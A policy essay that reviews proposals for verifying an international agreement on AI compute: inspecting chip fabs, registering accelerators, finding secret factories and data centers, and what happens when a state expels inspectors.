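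Inspectors could also examine a chip's design instead of relying on its appearance. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) points out that foundries can see much of a chip's design because designers have to use a kit specific to the foundry's process. Analysts can estimate performance from the design files or by taking apart a finished chip. The paper also suggests enlisting Synopsys, Cadence and Siemens, which make chip-design software.

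Design files would be the quickest evidence, but the foundry and the designer might both answer to the government under suspicion. Inspectors could avoid that problem by tearing down a few chips chosen at random from a production line, which would be practical and would make it risky to misdescribe a whole product line.

A size test like the one in the American foundry rule would largely avoid the question of what each chip is for. A treaty that counted every large die made on an advanced process would not need to define an AI chip precisely. China and the United States would have to agree on the threshold, but that seems easier than agreeing on each chip's purpose.

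### Secrets

Chipmakers guard yields and customer lists closely, and would be especially reluctant to show them to a rival government's inspectors. Arms control treaties have protected secrets by limiting what inspectors can do. The host typically escorts them, controls their travel, supplies some of their equipment and checks the rest, while the inspectors may test the equipment for sabotage. Baker argues that governments have accepted worse exposure than AI monitoring would involve, since Washington and Moscow told each other where their nuclear weapon bases were.

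The comparison with missile treaties is more convincing for data centers than for fabs. The location of a missile base is sensitive, but a treaty partner with satellites probably already knew it. Fab inspectors would want the numbers that fabs keep secret, and SMIC's numbers would also help Washington tighten its export controls.

The draft treaty would give Beijing a reason to accept factory monitoring, because AI chip sales between members would have a presumption of approval and sales to outsiders a presumption of denial. Shavit also suggests that reliable monitoring could let chipmakers resume sales to markets closed by export controls. China might well disclose some of SMIC's secrets in exchange for access to accelerators made by TSMC, but it would have to trust Washington not to cut off sales again once inspectors had the information.

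Taiwan complicates any such agreement because inspecting TSMC would require the Taiwanese government's consent, and Beijing does not recognize that government's authority to give it.

Inspections could also interrupt production. Baker estimates that inspecting AI chips would cost about as much as nuclear inspections do, relative to the world economy, but this assumes that inspectors can check a fab's output without stopping production. At a large nuclear site, a full inventory can occupy ten inspectors for one to two weeks, usually with the plant shut down, which few chipmakers would accept. Fabs already count the wafers in each carrier whenever it docks at a machine, so inspectors could take inventory without stopping the line if they can find a way to trust the machines' counts.

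Shavit warns, based on the history of arms control, that very strict checks can make states less likely to comply. A modest system could therefore be more useful than a thorough one if it is the only one both sides would accept.

### Secret factories

Undeclared sites have been the hardest problem in nuclear inspections. Baker identifies four countries where the IAEA investigated what turned out to be undeclared nuclear facilities: Iraq, Iran, North Korea and Syria. Tips from national intelligence agencies mainly or entirely prompted the investigations in the last three. In Iraq, the UN Security Council had given inspectors exceptional powers after the Gulf War. The agency's ordinary procedures were not the main source in any of the four cases. Inspectors were still useful, because intelligence is often ambiguous or politically suspect, and a visit can settle the matter in a way other governments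 will believe.

An advanced fab should be easier to find than a small enrichment plant. Scher and Thiergart think that a secret chip supply chain would be very difficult to build, and that rules with a whistleblower program might be enough to detect one. Shavit and Baker both propose monitoring sales of chipmaking equipment, so that a new fab would show up in its suppliers' order books. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025), a list of measures that governments might need, also includes watching industrial sites for new construction.

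All of these methods would be hardest to apply in China. SMIC makes 7 nm-class chips without EUV machines, so inspectors could not rule out advanced production at a Chinese fab just because it had no EUV machines. A growing share of the fab's other equipment may also come from Chinese suppliers that report to no foreign government. Huawei reportedly acquired plants under other companies' names, which suggests that disguised ownership is a more likely problem than a hidden building. Satellites could photograph such a plant every day without showing who controls it or what it makes. An agreement would need to give inspectors the right to enter any advanced fab, including those declared as making something else.

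*How to Catch a GPU* predicts that secret fabs will become feasible if AI training comes to need much less computing power, because smaller and simpler plants would then be enough. It says inspectors would lose track of hidden data centers first, because a fab is larger and easier to find.

*The Closing Window* (2026) urges governments to delay the spread of fabs by allowing chipmaking equipment only into places likely to comply with a future inspection system. This would keep the number of factories small, but countries without them would have to accept permanent dependence on those that already have them, which China has spent years trying to escape.

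### Chips that already exist

Monitoring a factory does not cover the chips it has already shipped. In 2023 Shavit wrote that companies had sold hundreds of thousands of AI chips. Epoch AI's *How to Catch a GPU* now counts 20.2 million, of which analysts can trace 15.7 million to an owner. Of the remaining 4.5 million, they attribute 1.1 million to China without naming the companies. The rest belong to smaller firms and unknown buyers. According to the paper, further work will probably identify most of them, leaving on the order of a million unaccounted for.

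Shavit hoped that old chips would gradually stop mattering as newer ones outclassed them. Scher and colleagues disagree, because the danger comes from the absolute number of unmonitored chips, whatever their share of the total. Their draft would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations, which sixteen H100s would take about two years to reach. If the work could be divided without loss, 1,000 H100s would reach it in 12 days. Under a limit that strict, even a tiny fraction of the existing stock matters, while a much higher limit would make Shavit's optimism more reasonable.

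The draft therefore gives governments 120 days to find every group of more than sixteen H100s, or the equivalent, and move it to declared sites. They would update their registers at least every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving chips. A broken chip would stay on the register until officials certified its destruction, which fixes one weakness of a register based on factory and sales records.

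Satellites can reliably identify data centers above about 10 megawatts, or 10,000 H100s, largely from their cooling equipment. Smaller sites are harder to identify. A site with 1,000 H100s uses air-cooled chillers much like those at hospitals and hotels, and 100 H100s fit in a 12-meter shipping container. *How to Catch a GPU* could not rule out secret sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100s if their owners tried to hide them.

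Factory and sales records could reduce the share of AI accelerators that are unaccounted for. Police and intelligence agencies would still have to search for the rest, and neither state would believe what the other's police reported.

### When a state expels the inspectors

These proposals don't physically prevent a government from expelling inspectors. Shavit presents this as a strength, because a system that depends on continuing consent respects national sovereignty. But states do withdraw consent, as Russia did during its invasion of Ukraine when it suspended its participation in New START, a treaty that had allowed 18 on-site inspections a year. After invading Kuwait, Iraq planned to take uranium for a weapon from a reactor under IAEA monitoring, but it abandoned the plan after bombing destroyed other equipment it needed.

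A government that left an AI agreement would have a similar head start, since it would control every accelerator in its monitored data centers. It could also keep its fabs running. Huawei's expected 2026 output is equivalent to 880,000 H100s, or about 73,000 a month. The departure would be obvious, though, and the other members could respond with sanctions or, under the draft by Scher and colleagues, with stronger action.

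The draft would let its governing council limit the head start by capping annual chip production at roughly what is needed to replace old chips, with modest growth. It is stricter about chipmaking equipment than about chips, because a chip is useful for a few years while the equipment can supply a country with chips for much longer. Any transfer of equipment would need a consensus of the council, which would initially consist of the United States and China, so each could block the other's equipment imports.

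A cap slows the growth of the stock but lets the factories keep running. Closing them would give far more warning, since Scher and colleagues estimate that a country might need a decade or more to rebuild if the existing chips and the supply chain were both gone. Satellite images and electricity use could also confirm a closure from outside, according to *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*. Scher and colleagues decided against closing the factories because they were not convinced that the extra warning was worth losing all the useful work that AI chips do. Keeping the factories open makes the agreement easier to sign, but also makes it easier for a country to leave.

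### What could start soon

Scher and Thiergart estimate how long it would take to design and introduce each measure.

| Measure | Technical feasibility | Time needed |
|---|---|---|
| Inspectors, cameras and staff interviews at fabs | High | Under 1 year |
| Register of chip owners and locations | High | Under 1 year |
| Intelligence work to find unregistered factories | High | Under 1 year |
| Tracking of raw materials and component parts | Medium | 1 to 3 years |
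| Location checks that time a chip's reply | High | 2 to 4 years |
| Chips that show signs of tampering | High | 1 to 5 years |
| Secure add-on devices that can enforce a range of rules | Medium | 2 to 5 years |

Scher and Thiergart use "high" to mean that they know of no major technological obstacle, and "medium" to mean that fewer than 200 experts could probably solve the remaining problems in a year. Their estimates assume that governments everywhere would respond as urgently as the United States did after the attacks of September 11, 2001. They call their assumptions very optimistic and have low confidence in most of the figures.

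The measures at the top of the table depend more on staff and permission than on new technology. Fabs already produce wafer counts, test maps and shipping records that could form the first declarations. The measures that take years mostly apply to chips after they leave the factory. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* relies mainly on measures of this second kind, combining security features in chips and separate monitoring devices with sources such as whistleblowers, and finds that significant research is still needed before states could be confident in them. Until then, inspectors would have to visit data centers to make checks that secure chips might eventually allow remotely.

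Governments could do some preparation without a treaty. The export checks that Avellar and Grunewald describe would give officials practice at tracking chips. Baker recommends building a limited system first and expanding it when governments become more worried, because the strongest nuclear inspection systems all grew out of weaker ones. Inspections to stop the spread of nuclear weapons began with research reactors and later covered all of a country's nuclear facilities. Washington and Moscow accepted inspections of intermediate-range missiles before they allowed them for long-range ones.

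Starting slowly would create a problem for monitoring accelerators that it did not create for reactors. NVIDIA alone is making millions of accelerators a year, and inspectors would later have to find each one that shipped before monitoring began.
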